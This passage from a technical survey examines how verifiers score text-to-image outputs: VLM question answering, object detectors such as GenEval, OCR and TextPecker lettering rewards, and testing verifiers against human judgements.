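Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one VLM answers all the questions about a picture, and some correlation helps. Suppose the VLM reads an image properly 95% of the time, confirming every requirement that is met, and misreads it the other 5%, confirming none of them. The overall rate is still 95%, but the correct image now passes all eight questions 95% of the time, and the one with the misspelt sign does so 9.5% of the time. The expected gap between their mean scores is still 0.11, because correlation does not affect expected values, but the mean now ranks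 the correct image higher 86% of the time.

Correlated errors are harmful when several false answers have the same cause. A picture without a cup should get three "no" answers, for the cup, its colour and its position. If the errors were independent, it would pass all eight questions less than once in a thousand tries (0.95⁵ × 0.10³). But a VLM that mistakes a blue bowl for the cup will probably also say that the cup is blue and that the apples are to its left. If the three false answers always occur together, the picture passes 7.7% of the time, about a hundred times as often. The dependency graph doesn't prevent this, because the answer to the parent question is itself wrong.

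A VLM can also make the same error on every image. If it can never read the sign's lettering, every image loses the same eighth of a point. The ranking by mean score stays the same, but every image fails under all-must-pass. A false-yes rate of 10% could equally mean that the VLM always misses one type of defect and catches all the others. If it always misses swapped letters, adding more images or more questions about the cup won't reveal them.

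### When the right answer is "no"

Scorers that use the probability of "yes" assume that "yes" is always the right answer. For "a clown without a balloon", a question writer may well produce "Is there a balloon?", and a picture with a balloon then scores higher than one without. In training, that answer would push the generator towards the mistake. Huang and colleagues deal with this by rewording such questions. DEPICT, which Ramos and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the wording alone and has the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption without the image. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

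a = P(yes | image) · P(yes | caption) + P(no | image) · P(no | caption)

Suppose the VLM assigns a 97% probability, based on the caption, that there should be no balloon. If it assigns a 90% probability that a picture has no balloon, agreement is 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.97, or 0.88. If it assigns a 90% probability that a picture does have one, agreement is 0.12. Using the probability of "yes" alone would score these pictures 0.10 and 0.90, wrongly favoring the picture that probably has a balloon.

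DEPICT weights each question by |P(yes | caption) − P(no | caption)|, so a question that the caption doesn't clearly answer gets little weight. It then takes the simple average of the weighted result and VQAScore.

Ramos and colleagues tested negation on 5,914 photographs, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones, many of them with phrases like "no people". Ranking captions with Qwen3.5-27B by the probability of "yes" alone, the scoring rule of Soft-TIFA from the GenEval 2 benchmark, put the correct one first 19.1% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. Agreement raised this to 88.3%. VQAScore already reached 84.7% because its single question contains the negation, so agreement mostly fixes a problem that decomposition introduced.

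The fix matters less where negation is rare. In GenAI-Bench, where the expected answer to about 3% of the questions is "no", scoring by agreement with weighting raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.546 to 0.671. The correlation stayed at 0.76 in the TIFA collection, which has almost no such questions, and fell from 0.636 to 0.612 in RichHF, a third collection.

The full method, with VQAScore merged in, did better than either half on all three collections:

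| Rank correlation with human ratings | GenAI-Bench | TIFA collection | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question list scored by agreement | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Only the gain on GenAI-Bench is clearly larger than sampling error. Across 11 VLMs and five test sets, DEPICT scored higher than its best training-free rival in 43 of 55 comparisons. Of those wins, 23 were statistically significant, and DEPICT had one significant loss. A developer with a small verifier may gain less. With Qwen3-VL-4B, DEPICT beat VQAScore by 0.033 on the TIFA collection and by almost nothing on the other two. It also took about five times as long per image, although a developer who scores many images of one prompt only has to write the questions and answer them from the caption once.

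Merging VQAScore with the question list helps to the extent that the two fail on different images. They ranked 19% of GenAI-Bench's image pairs differently, and on those pairs the merged score was right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for VQAScore and 47% for the question list. But on Winoground their errors had a correlation of 0.52. In one failure on the negation test, the VLM detected a bottle in a photograph that had none. It answered the question about the bottle wrongly and gave the false caption a higher VQAScore than the true one, "A bottle is not shown". Ramos and colleagues suggest using different models for the image and the caption, so that a shared bias is not mistaken for agreement. That would not have helped with the bottle, because the answer from the caption was right and only a second way of examining the image could have corrected the mistake.

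## Checking objects, counts, colours and positions with a detector

A VLM that reports a bottle where there is none may well repeat the error when someone rewords the question. An object detector examines the picture differently, producing a list of boxes, each with a label such as "apple" and a confidence between 0 and 1. An ordinary program can then count the boxes and compare their coordinates. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses this method in a benchmark for comparing generators, and other researchers later turned it into a training reward.

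### From boxes to a verdict

GenEval has 553 prompts of six types, all made from templates.

| Task | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four giraffes |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a bench left of a bear |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign |

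The objects come from the 80 classes of MS COCO, a set of labelled photographs that most detectors are trained on. The counts run from two to four, and there are ten colours. Grey is excluded because grey objects tend to look nearly black or white.

The detector is Mask2Former, which also outlines each object's pixels. GenEval normally keeps all detections with confidence above 0.3. But when a picture has several objects of one type, the detector tends to add extra boxes with low confidence, so the counting task uses a threshold of 0.9. This raised agreement with people on counting from 0.37 to 0.65 in Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

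To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the object's outline gray. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, then picks which of the ten colours fits best. Cropping and painting matter most when a prompt has two coloured objects. On these prompts, CLIP's answers matched people's no better than chance when it was given the whole picture (a kappa of 0.01), but the kappa rose to 0.49 with cropping and painting. The kappa between people was 0.65.

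For positions, the program compares the centres of the boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if

x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal position of a centre and w the width of a box. If the boxes are each 100 pixels wide, the centres must be more than 20 pixels apart. Without this margin, a shift of one pixel would be enough to put one object to the right of another, even when the two overlap so much that people see no offset.

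An image passes if it meets every requirement. When it fails, the program outputs the reason, such as a missing object or a wrong count. A generator's score is the share of its images that pass, averaged over the six tasks.

To test these verdicts, Ghosh and colleagues had five people describe each of 1,200 images, two thirds of them from two generators and the rest from a search of real pictures. GenEval agreed with an individual's judgment 83% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned separately for each task, agreed with individuals 80% of the time and with the unanimous judgments 87% of the time. GenEval's overall advantage was therefore small, but it was larger on counting (82% against 73%) and position (82% against 68%). On position, GenEval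 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

High agreement can also mean that a task is easy. On single objects, GenEval agreed with people 95% of the time, but its kappa was about 0 because nearly all the images were correct, and a program that passed every image would have agreed with them as often. The generators in this test are several years old, and a detector's agreement with people can change when the images do.

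### When a tool should replace a question

GenEval can check only prompts that fit its templates. *Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023) introduced VPEval, which is designed to handle freely written prompts by sending each requirement to a suitable module. GPT-3.5 reads the prompt and writes a short program that calls the modules. One module finds objects with Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any description instead of a fixed list of labels. The same module estimates the objects' depth, so the program can check "in front of" and "behind". Another module reads text, and a third uses BLIP-2, a VLM, to answer questions about the image. The final score is the average of the modules' results.

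For the prompt about the apples, the cup and the sign, such a program would query BLIP-2 about the colours and use the detector and the text reader for the rest.

Two experts judged 100 images for each of five skills. The table gives the rank correlation of their judgments with BLIP-2's answers and with the outputs of VPEval's specialist modules.

| Skill | BLIP-2 answering questions | Specialist modules |
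|---|---|---|
| Object is present | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Count | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Spatial relation | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Relative size | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Text | 0.31 | 0.86 |

With 100 images per skill, only the gaps on presence and text are clearly too large to be due to chance. The text reader was far better than the VLM on text, and the detector was worse than the VLM at deciding whether an object was present. The presence figures are based on few failures, since most of the generators drew the requested object more than 90% of the time.

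Cho, Zala and Bansal then used BLIP-2 for presence, relations and size, and kept the tools for counts and text. Over all 500 images, the correlation was 0.79 with this mixture, 0.74 with the tools alone and 0.65 with BLIP-2 alone. The advantage was smaller on a more varied set of 160 prompts, where the mixture scored 0.60 and TIFA's questions, answered by the same BLIP-2, scored 0.56. About 86% of the elements in those prompts were objects and attributes, for which a VLM works well.

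A tool should replace a question to a VLM if the tool can recognise the relevant objects or text, a program can compute the answer from its output, and it agrees with human judgements better than the VLM does on that skill. In 2023, lettering met all three conditions. Counting met only the first two, because the detector and the VLM, BLIP-2, tied. Current VLMs are much better than BLIP-2, so developers have to repeat the comparison with the models they intend to use.

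Even when a detector and a VLM are equally accurate, the detector has the advantage that its boxes show which objects it counted. If it counts four apples in a picture of three, a developer can draw the boxes and see where the extra one is, whereas a VLM's "no" doesn't show where the error lies. The detector may also make mistakes on different images from the VLM, which would make it useful as a second opinion.

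### From benchmark to reward

Since a pass/fail verdict gives no training signal when every image fails, Liu and colleagues kept GenEval's detector but replaced the verdict with partial credit. For a requested number of objects, the credit is

r = 1 − |N_found − N_requested| / N_requested

If the prompt asks for three apples, three detected boxes earn a reward of 1, two or four earn 2/3, and six earn 0. For colours and positions, an image earns part of the reward when the object count is right and the rest when the colour or position is right too.

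The training prompts came from GenEval's templates. Liu and colleagues removed every prompt that was also in the test set, including prompts that differed from a test prompt only in the order of their two objects, and weighted the rest towards the tasks Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did badly. The ratio was seven position prompts to five on counting, three on attribute binding, one on colours and one on two objects, with none on single objects.

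Training raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system. Counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95 and position from 0.24 to 0.99. The gains extended to objects and counts not covered in training. In a separate run that trained on only 60 of the 80 object classes, the score on prompts about the other 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48, although training had covered only two to four.

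These scores all come from the detector that supplied the reward. Although the test prompts were new, the detector could make the same mistakes in the test as it did in training. The scores also don't measure how good the pictures look. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, training reached the same 0.95 with visibly poorer images.

### At least three, or exactly three

The score of 0.95 also depends on how GenEval treats extra objects. Under the official rule, an image passes if the detector finds at least the requested number of each object and the most confident detections have the right colour and position. Only the counting task sets an upper limit, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

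The reward that Liu and colleagues released reaches its maximum only when the number is exactly right. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, call this the strict rule. They generated 32 images for each of the 553 prompts with the original and the trained model and scored them both ways. The table gives the share of images that pass.

| Task | Original, official | Original, strict | Trained, official | Trained, strict |
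|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Attribute binding | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| All prompts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The trained model scores 0.94 under the official rule and 0.91 under the strict one. The original model's two scores differ by 0.13, so the same training appears to add 0.30 under the official rule and 0.40 under the strict one. Someone who compares a strict score with another group's official score could easily mistake the change of rule for progress. Counting scores are the same under both rules because the official counting check already has an upper limit.

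Suppose the detector finds four apples in an image for the running prompt, which asks for three. GenEval has no prompts that combine a number, colours and a position, so a developer has to decide how to count. The image passes if "three" means at least three, but fails if it means exactly three, as in GenEval's counting task. Most people who ask for three apples would presumably object to a fourth, so the exact count suits this prompt. For "a book and a laptop", it is less clear that a second book is a mistake.

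A graded reward can separate images that fail for different reasons. For illustration, leave out the sign and take the mean of five credits, for the number of apples, their colour, the number of cups, the cup's colour, and the position. Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues (2026), in *DualHeads*, explain that the released reward grants the credit for an object's colour or position only if its count is exact. The same condition here gives these results:

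| The detector finds | Count credit for apples | Reward | At least three | Exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three red apples left of a blue cup | 1 | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| Three red apples right of a blue cup | 1 | 0.80 | fail | fail |
| Four red apples left of a blue cup | 2/3 | 0.53 | pass | fail |
| Two red apples left of a blue cup | 2/3 | 0.53 | fail | fail |
| Seven red apples left of a blue cup | −1/3 | 0.33 | pass | fail |

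The fourth apple lowers the score by 0.47, although the count credit falls by only a third, because the image also loses the credits for the apples' colour and position. The four-apple image scores well below the one with the apples on the wrong side, which training would favour if a group contained only the four faulty images in the table. Favouring that image may be a useful intermediate step, since the next group might include an image with three apples in the right place, but the preference reflects the reward's design more than any user's view of which mistake is worse.

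Zhang and Liu found the same effect on GenEval's position prompts. In the original model's images, 16% had both objects in the requested arrangement and received the full reward. Another 24% had both objects in some other arrangement and received 0.75. (This is higher than two thirds because the released code records both a 0 and a 1 when the position is wrong, so it averages four credits instead of three.) In 38%, one object was missing or doubled, and the reward was a third. The remaining 22% received zero or a negative reward.

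The grading provides a signal on hard prompts. Across all six tasks, the original model failed all 32 tries on 47 prompts, but 45 of those prompts produced at least two different rewards. Credit for position is all-or-nothing, however, so a group with no correctly arranged image can teach the model to draw both objects but not where to put them.

### When the detector is wrong

Detectors sometimes draw two boxes around one object, so three apples may be counted as four. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes any other box with the same label that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Ghosh and colleagues found that this remedy did not improve agreement with people on counting.

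A likely reason is that the overlap between boxes doesn't distinguish a duplicate box from a box around a neighbouring object. Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one lies 30 pixels to the right of the other. They share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.54. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program deletes one of them whether they surround the same apple or two apples, one partly behind the other. Comparing outlines of the visible parts would work better, because they share nearly all their pixels if they trace the same apple and almost none if they trace different ones. This doesn't help when the detector makes the opposite error and merges several overlapping objects into one box, which Ghosh and colleagues also observed.

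Raising the threshold removes many duplicates, but it can also remove real objects. If a detector draws four boxes around three apples, with confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.45, a threshold of 0.9 leaves three boxes and a threshold of 0.3 leaves all four. If the third apple is half hidden and its box scores 0.80 instead, the higher threshold leaves two. The choice is harder when the prompt also asks for a cup, because GenEval would use 0.9 to count the apples and 0.3 to find the cup.

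The threshold also casts some doubt on the strict scores. According to Zhu and colleagues, the reward program uses 0.9 for counting prompts and 0.3 for all others. For those other prompts, the strict rule therefore requires an exact count at 0.3, the setting that produced surplus boxes in GenEval's tests. Zhang and Liu report that 13% of the original model's images fail the strict rule only because they contain surplus objects, and that training reduces this to under 3%. Some of those objects may have been duplicate boxes, in which case training could have raised the strict score partly by making the images easier for the detector to parse. Zhang and Liu did not have people check the images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

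A detector is also limited by its vocabulary. GenEval's detector recognises only COCO's 80 classes, which include apples and cups but no sign other than a stop sign, so it could not confirm that the running prompt's sign exists. Ghosh and colleagues note that the detector can count people but not the fingers on their hands, and that it does badly on clip art because it learned mostly from photographs. A detector that accepts any description avoids this vocabulary limit, but VPEval's results on object presence show that it can still be unreliable at recognising the objects described.

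Some prompts also have a reasonable reading that the detector's labels exclude. When the prompt is "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws a purple toy, which fails because COCO has separate classes for bears and teddy bears. Zhang and Liu found that all 128 images from the original model failed, as did all 32 from the trained model. When they scored the same images as teddy bears, every one passed. The model also draws an orange in its usual colour for "a brown orange" and a bird of prey for "a black kite and a green bear". A version trained without the penalty for moving away from the original learned to draw a purple animal, which passed every time. This is hard to call an improvement in faithfulness, since a person who asked for a purple bear might have been happy with the toy.

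Colour checks can fail when an object has a hole, because the outline may include the hole and CLIP then classifies the colour of whatever shows through. CLIP must also assign one of the ten colours, even to an apple that is half red and half green.

### Giving the detector a gradient

Group-relative training needs only a score for each finished image. It works by trial and error, because a count of four doesn't show which pixels to change. If the count varied smoothly with the pixels, a program could calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the count (the gradient) and use that to adjust the generator or its starting noise directly. But an ordinary count changes in jumps. It stays at four while the confidence in the fourth apple falls from 0.93 to 0.91, and drops to three only when the confidence falls below the detector's threshold.

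A soft count solves this by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a steep S-shaped curve:

soft count = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−50(pᵢ − 0.9)))

Here pᵢ is the confidence of box i, 0.9 is the threshold, and 50 sets the steepness. For confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93, the ordinary count is 4 and the soft count is 3.68. If the last confidence falls to 0.92, the ordinary count is still 4, but the soft count drops to 3.59. A program adjusting the image to show three apples can therefore use the soft count to measure progress before the ordinary count changes. The risk is that the soft count depends on the detector's confidence, which might fall because an apple is fading or because a few altered pixels make an intact apple harder to recognise.

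Zhu and colleagues obtain a gradient without using the detector's internals. Their method, DualHeads, trains a small network, the reward head, to predict which images of a prompt the detector scored higher. The head receives each image with noise added and works from the internal features of a frozen image generator. Because the head is a smooth function of the image, its gradient can be used to update the generator being trained. A second small network learns to distinguish that generator's images from a pool of reference images, and the generator is also trained to make this distinction harder, which keeps its images close to the pool.

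They applied this to a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that makes an image in four steps instead of 40. It scored 0.90 on GenEval, with 0.91 on counting, 0.90 on position and 0.76 on attribute binding. Liu and colleagues' model scored somewhat higher, at 0.95, but takes ten times as many steps per image. The score depended heavily on the reference images. It fell to 0.73 when Zhu and colleagues replaced a pool of images from the original model with pictures from Google's Nano Banana, even though the detector and its reward stayed the same.

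The reward head is another verifier that can make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator inherits the head's errors as well as the flaws of the original reward. If the detector labels every purple toy a "teddy bear", a head that predicts the detector's scores perfectly will also give those pictures lower scores.

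## Checking written text with character recognition

To check lettering, developers use optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program outputs the characters it finds in an image. A second program then computes the edit distance between this output and the target, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Liu and colleagues reward an image with

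r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_e is the edit distance and N_ref is the number of characters in the target. If the sign should read FRESH and the recogniser outputs FRESK, the distance is 1 and the reward is 0.8. Swapping two letters, as in FRSEH, takes two edits and leaves 0.6. If the H is deformed but the recogniser still outputs an H, the image scores 1.0.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward on 20,000 prompts of the form "A sign that says", followed by text in quotation marks. On 1,000 test prompts, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. They measured accuracy with the same formula as the reward, so a deformed H that passes in training also passes in the test. DualHeads, the four-step method described above, also reached 92% with an OCR reward.

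### Extra words and partial matches

The formula penalises surplus text heavily. If the target is FRESH, a sign that reads FRESH FRUIT scores 0, the same as a blank one, because removing the second word takes at least as many edits as the target has letters. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026) uses a version that gives full credit if the target occurs anywhere in the recogniser's output, ignoring spaces and capitals. FRESH FRUIT then scores 1, but so do REFRESHING and a correct sign surrounded by gibberish. A single wrong letter can also lower the score from 1 to 0. FRESK FRUIT scores 0 because the target no longer occurs in the output, so the surplus letters count again.

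Many prompts request several pieces of text. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) splits the recogniser's output at line breaks and punctuation, compares each target with the closest segment, and averages the results. It caps each distance at the target's length, so a missing text loses only its own share of the reward. If a prompt asks for FRESH and OPEN and the image shows only FRESH, the score is 0.5. A target also gets full credit if it appears inside a longer segment, so surplus text is again not penalised. Dropping one letter from the paper's example, "First Place Winner", lowers that target's score by a sixteenth, while dropping one from FRESH would lower its score by a fifth.

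Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, do penalise surplus text. Their reward has three parts:

reward = completeness + similarity − penalty

Completeness is the share of target words that the recogniser finds spelled exactly right. Similarity compares each target word with the closest recognised word, using edit distance divided by the length of the longer word. Both parts are weighted by the recogniser's confidence. The penalty is 0.6 times the mismatch between the letters in the target text and those in the recognised text, ignoring their order, divided by the total number of letters in both.

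The table applies the three rules to the running prompt's sign, assuming that the recogniser is fully confident.

| Lettering | Edit distance only | Full credit for a substring | Three-part reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| FRESH, with a deformed H read as H | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| FRESK | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 0.7 |
| FRSEH | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FRESH FRUIT | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
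| REFRESHING | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The three-part reward gives the most sensible ranking. It could penalise the deformed H if the deformity lowers the recogniser's confidence, though a generator might raise that confidence by drawing larger and bolder letters. None of the rules checks where the lettering is, so FRESH painted on the cup scores as highly as FRESH on the sign.

Sun and colleagues used their reward to train NextFlow, a generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine grids of tokens. On CVTG-2K, a text-rendering benchmark, the share of words it spelled correctly rose from 55% to 78%. They also changed the training algorithm, so the result doesn't show how much the reward's design contributed.

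### Recognisers that read through defects

Developers train recognisers to recover text from blurred or partly hidden letters, because people who scan damaged documents want the words. This training makes recognisers unsuited to judging whether a generator drew the letters properly. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they fail. A recogniser may use its knowledge of the language to output the intended letter in place of the malformed one, or it may skip a badly blurred region as if it contained no text. Skipping the target word lowers the reward, but skipping garbled text elsewhere in the image, such as on a second sign, hides a defect.

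The researchers tested how well models report the number of malformed characters in an image. A report counts as correct if it is within about 30 to 40% of the annotators' number. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how often a model's reports are correct with how many flawed images it catches. On English images, three specialist OCR models scored 0, GPT-5 scored 0.17, and the best general vision-language model, a reasoning version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, scored 0.21. TextPecker, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that the researchers fine-tuned for this task, scored 0.86, while the original scored 0.03.

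The OCR models were almost certain to score zero, because they output characters and have no symbol for "malformed". The comparison with VLMs is more informative, since they received the same instructions as TextPecker on how to mark flawed letters. But TextPecker was also trained on images labelled in the same way, and the general VLMs date from 2025. The test also compares only the total number of flagged letters, so a model could flag the wrong letters and still match the correct total.

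### Scoring shape as well as spelling

TextPecker's training data has 1.4 million samples, each either a whole image or a single region of text. For about half, annotators corrected an OCR model's output and replaced each malformed character with a marker. A program generated the rest, including malformed Chinese characters made by deleting, inserting or swapping strokes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues added these synthetic errors because Chinese has more than 8,000 characters, too many for people to label every way each can be malformed.

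The reward is the average of two scores. The score for shape is

S_Q = 1 − 5 · (malformed characters / all characters)

with negative values set to 0. The factor of 5 makes rare defects count for more. The score for meaning pairs the recognised words with the requested ones so that the total edit distance is as small as possible:

S_E = 1 − (sum of word distances + unmatched words) / max(words requested, words found)

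The distance between two words is their edit distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For FRESH FRUIT, one word matches and one is left over, so S_E is 0.5.

Because of the factor of 5, a short text with one malformed letter can get a lower reward than a cleanly drawn wrong word. Suppose TextPecker flags the H in FRESH. One character in five is malformed, so S_Q is 0. If the marker counts as one wrong letter, S_E is 0.8 and the reward is 0.4. A cleanly drawn FRESK gets 0.9, and a cleanly drawn COLD, which shares no letters with the target, gets 0.5. In a text of 100 letters, one malformed letter lowers S_Q only to 0.95, so the problem mostly affects short texts such as signs and labels.

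Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained three generators with this reward and with an ordinary OCR reward. For Flux.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter open model, they also added the changes one at a time. The table gives results on 314 English prompts, scored by TextPecker itself.

| Reward used to train Flux.1-dev | Malformed characters | Score for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.336 |
| Ordinary OCR with edit distance | 2.4% | 0.602 |
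| Ordinary OCR with word matching | 2.4% | 0.644 |
| TextPecker's recogniser with word matching | 1.6% | 0.702 |
| The same, plus the score for shape | 1.2% | 0.719 |

By this measure, training with the ordinary OCR reward removed most of the malformed letters, even though the recogniser cannot flag them. This is probably because the recogniser misreads badly deformed letters often enough to lower the reward. TextPecker removed half of the remaining malformed letters. More than a third of its gain in meaning over the ordinary reward came from word matching, which requires no new recogniser.

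The gains were smaller for the other two generators. On the same prompts, replacing the ordinary reward with TextPecker raised the score for meaning from 0.462 to 0.506 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.827 to 0.837 for Qwen-Image, a stronger open model.

TextPecker is both the reward and the judge here, so the generators may have learned to score well on TextPecker specifically. Three older benchmarks provide a partial check because they have their own text scores. Training with TextPecker beat training with the ordinary reward in nine of 11 comparisons on these benchmarks, and lost the other two by 0.004 or less. This supports the claim that spelling improved, but it is little evidence about letter shape, because these benchmarks use ordinary recognisers that overlook malformed letters.

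The two kinds of score disagreed in four of the 11 comparisons, and in two of those the gap was large. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored higher on CVTG-2K's own measure after training with TextPecker than with the ordinary reward (0.596 against 0.513), but lower on TextPecker's score for meaning (0.593 against 0.671). Flux.1-dev showed the same pattern on LongText-Bench, a benchmark of longer texts, with 0.811 against 0.736 on the benchmark's own measure and 0.672 against 0.707 on meaning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary OCR can overestimate accuracy on malformed text. But in both cases TextPecker's score for shape was at least as high after training with TextPecker, so extra or missing words seem a likelier explanation for the disagreement.

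### Components of Chinese characters

TextPecker replaces every malformed character with the same marker, whether one stroke is wrong or the whole character is a scribble. This matters most in Chinese, where characters are often built from reusable parts. For example, 明 ("bright") consists of 日 ("sun") to the left of 月 ("moon"). If a generator learns to draw the left half correctly, a reward for whole characters may not change until the right half is correct too. If all the images in a group fail on the same character, group-relative training then gets no signal for improving it.

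Xie, Ye and Chen therefore trained a recogniser that outputs components. It uses Ideographic Description Sequences, a Unicode notation in which 明 becomes three tokens, one for the side-by-side layout and one for each part. Their reward, IDSpect, compares the recognised tokens with those of the target:

r = 2C / (tokens in the target + tokens recognised)

where C is the number of target tokens that match. If the layout and 日 are right but the recogniser finds some other component in place of 月, the reward is 2 · 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. The full reward averages this with the OCR score that gives full credit for substrings.

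The TextPecker paper compares how three models judge one malformed character. An OCR model mistook it for another character, so it scored 0. A general VLM guessed the intended character from the surrounding text, so it scored 1. TextPecker flagged it as malformed, so it also scored 0, and the component reward was 0.22.

The table compares Qwen-Image after training with each reward, on 417 Chinese prompts, again with TextPecker as the judge.

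| Reward used to train Qwen-Image | Malformed characters | Score for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 0.810 |
| Ordinary OCR | 4.7% | 0.874 |
| TextPecker | 2.7% | 0.897 |
| IDSpect | 2.1% | 0.911 |

IDSpect scored higher even though the judge was its rival's own reward, which makes the result more convincing. On LongText-Bench, it scored 0.928 against 0.908 on meaning, but 0.972 against 0.974 on the benchmark's own score. However, Xie, Ye and Chen took the figures for the other rewards from the TextPecker paper and trained their own model with different software. The gaps are small enough that the training set-up could account for part of them.

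### What a smaller unit costs

The question "Does the sign read FRESH?" can be split into checks on each of the five letters, and each letter can be checked for the correct shape. A developer has reason to split a check further when it gives the same reward to two errors of different severity. Each split so far has required a new recogniser, which needs its own training data and makes its own mistakes.

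The main burden in building TextPecker was labelling about 690,000 samples by hand. Running it added little time, as 100 training steps with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 5.52 hours instead of 5.40. Learning to find defects from the hand-labelled data alone reduced the share of well-formed Chinese characters it read correctly from about 95% to 84%. Adding the synthetic images raised that share to 97%.

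The finished model still raises false alarms. On English images, about 22% of its reports of malformed letters did not match the annotators' count. It also has trouble telling defects from deliberate styling. On images from a Google generator not used for its training data, its F1 score was 0.75 for ordinary lettering and 0.57 for extremely stylised lettering. A generator trained on this reward might therefore learn to avoid decorative fonts, even when a prompt asks for one.

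The component recogniser needed no hand-labelling, because a program rendered a million images of text and looked up each character's components in a published database. The approach only works for scripts with such a database. The earlier problem can also recur, because a recogniser could identify the whole character and then output the components it should have, without checking whether they are in the picture. Xie, Ye and Chen discourage this by training on random strings in which rare characters are as frequent as common ones, so that context does not help identify a character. But the rendered characters are all correctly formed, so it is unclear how reliably the recogniser handles malformed ones.

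Smaller units are also harder to match with the target, because a picture may contain several blocks of text and the recogniser may return them in any order. When Xie, Ye and Chen joined the blocks in the order the recogniser returned them, the score for meaning was 0.886. It rose to 0.911 when they matched each block to the part of the target it fitted best. This gain of 0.025 is larger than the 0.014 by which their reward beat TextPecker's, so without this matching their component reward would have done worse than TextPecker's coarser check.

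## Testing a verifier against people before training on it

A generator trained on a verifier learns from the verifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so before training begins, a developer needs to know how often each check is wrong. The developer can test this by having people judge some images and measuring how well the verifier agrees with them. High agreement can still mean very little, because a program can do well on several common measures without looking at the picture.

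### Scores that need no image

The right answer to all eight questions about the apples, the cup and the sign is "yes". *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found the same skew in questions that Llama 2, a language model, wrote for TIFA, VPEval and the Davidsonian Scene Graph. For captions of COCO photographs, "yes" was the right answer to every scene-graph question and to more than 99% of the yes/no questions in the other two. TIFA and VPEval also use multiple-choice questions, in which the first option was right about 94% of the time.

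They argue that a program that always prints "yes" or the first option could replace the VLM and still score high. By their figures, it would score 100% on the scene graph's questions and about 97% on TIFA's. BLIP-2 scored 79% and 83% when it answered the questions about the photographs that the captions describe. Random guessing gives 33% and 43%, so a VLM can score far above chance and still do worse than a fixed answer.

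A verifier that always answers "yes" could not train a generator, since every image would get the same score. The practical danger is a VLM that answers from the picture some of the time and says "yes" the rest. Its average would look good, and most of its mistakes would raise the scores of faulty images.

To test how much the picture matters, Ross and colleagues swapped each image for a random one, and the scores fell sharply. But a text-only model given the same questions did almost as well as the VLM. Both results can hold because an unrelated picture gives the VLM evidence that the dog is missing, while a text-only model has no evidence against its guess that there is one.

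They also report that scores fall as the number of questions rises, with rank correlations between −0.92 and −0.97 on the COCO captions, and suggest that the question writer alone might supply enough information to predict the score. That suggestion seems too strong. On Winoground, the correlations for TIFA and VPEval were much weaker and none was statistically significant. One of these was −0.44 for a generator with 769 images, which would be highly significant if each image were a data point, so they probably correlated the average scores for each number of questions. Such averages can follow a trend closely even when individual images do not. The effect also cancels in group-relative training, because all the images in a group come from one prompt and have the same questions, but it matters in tests that mix short and long prompts.

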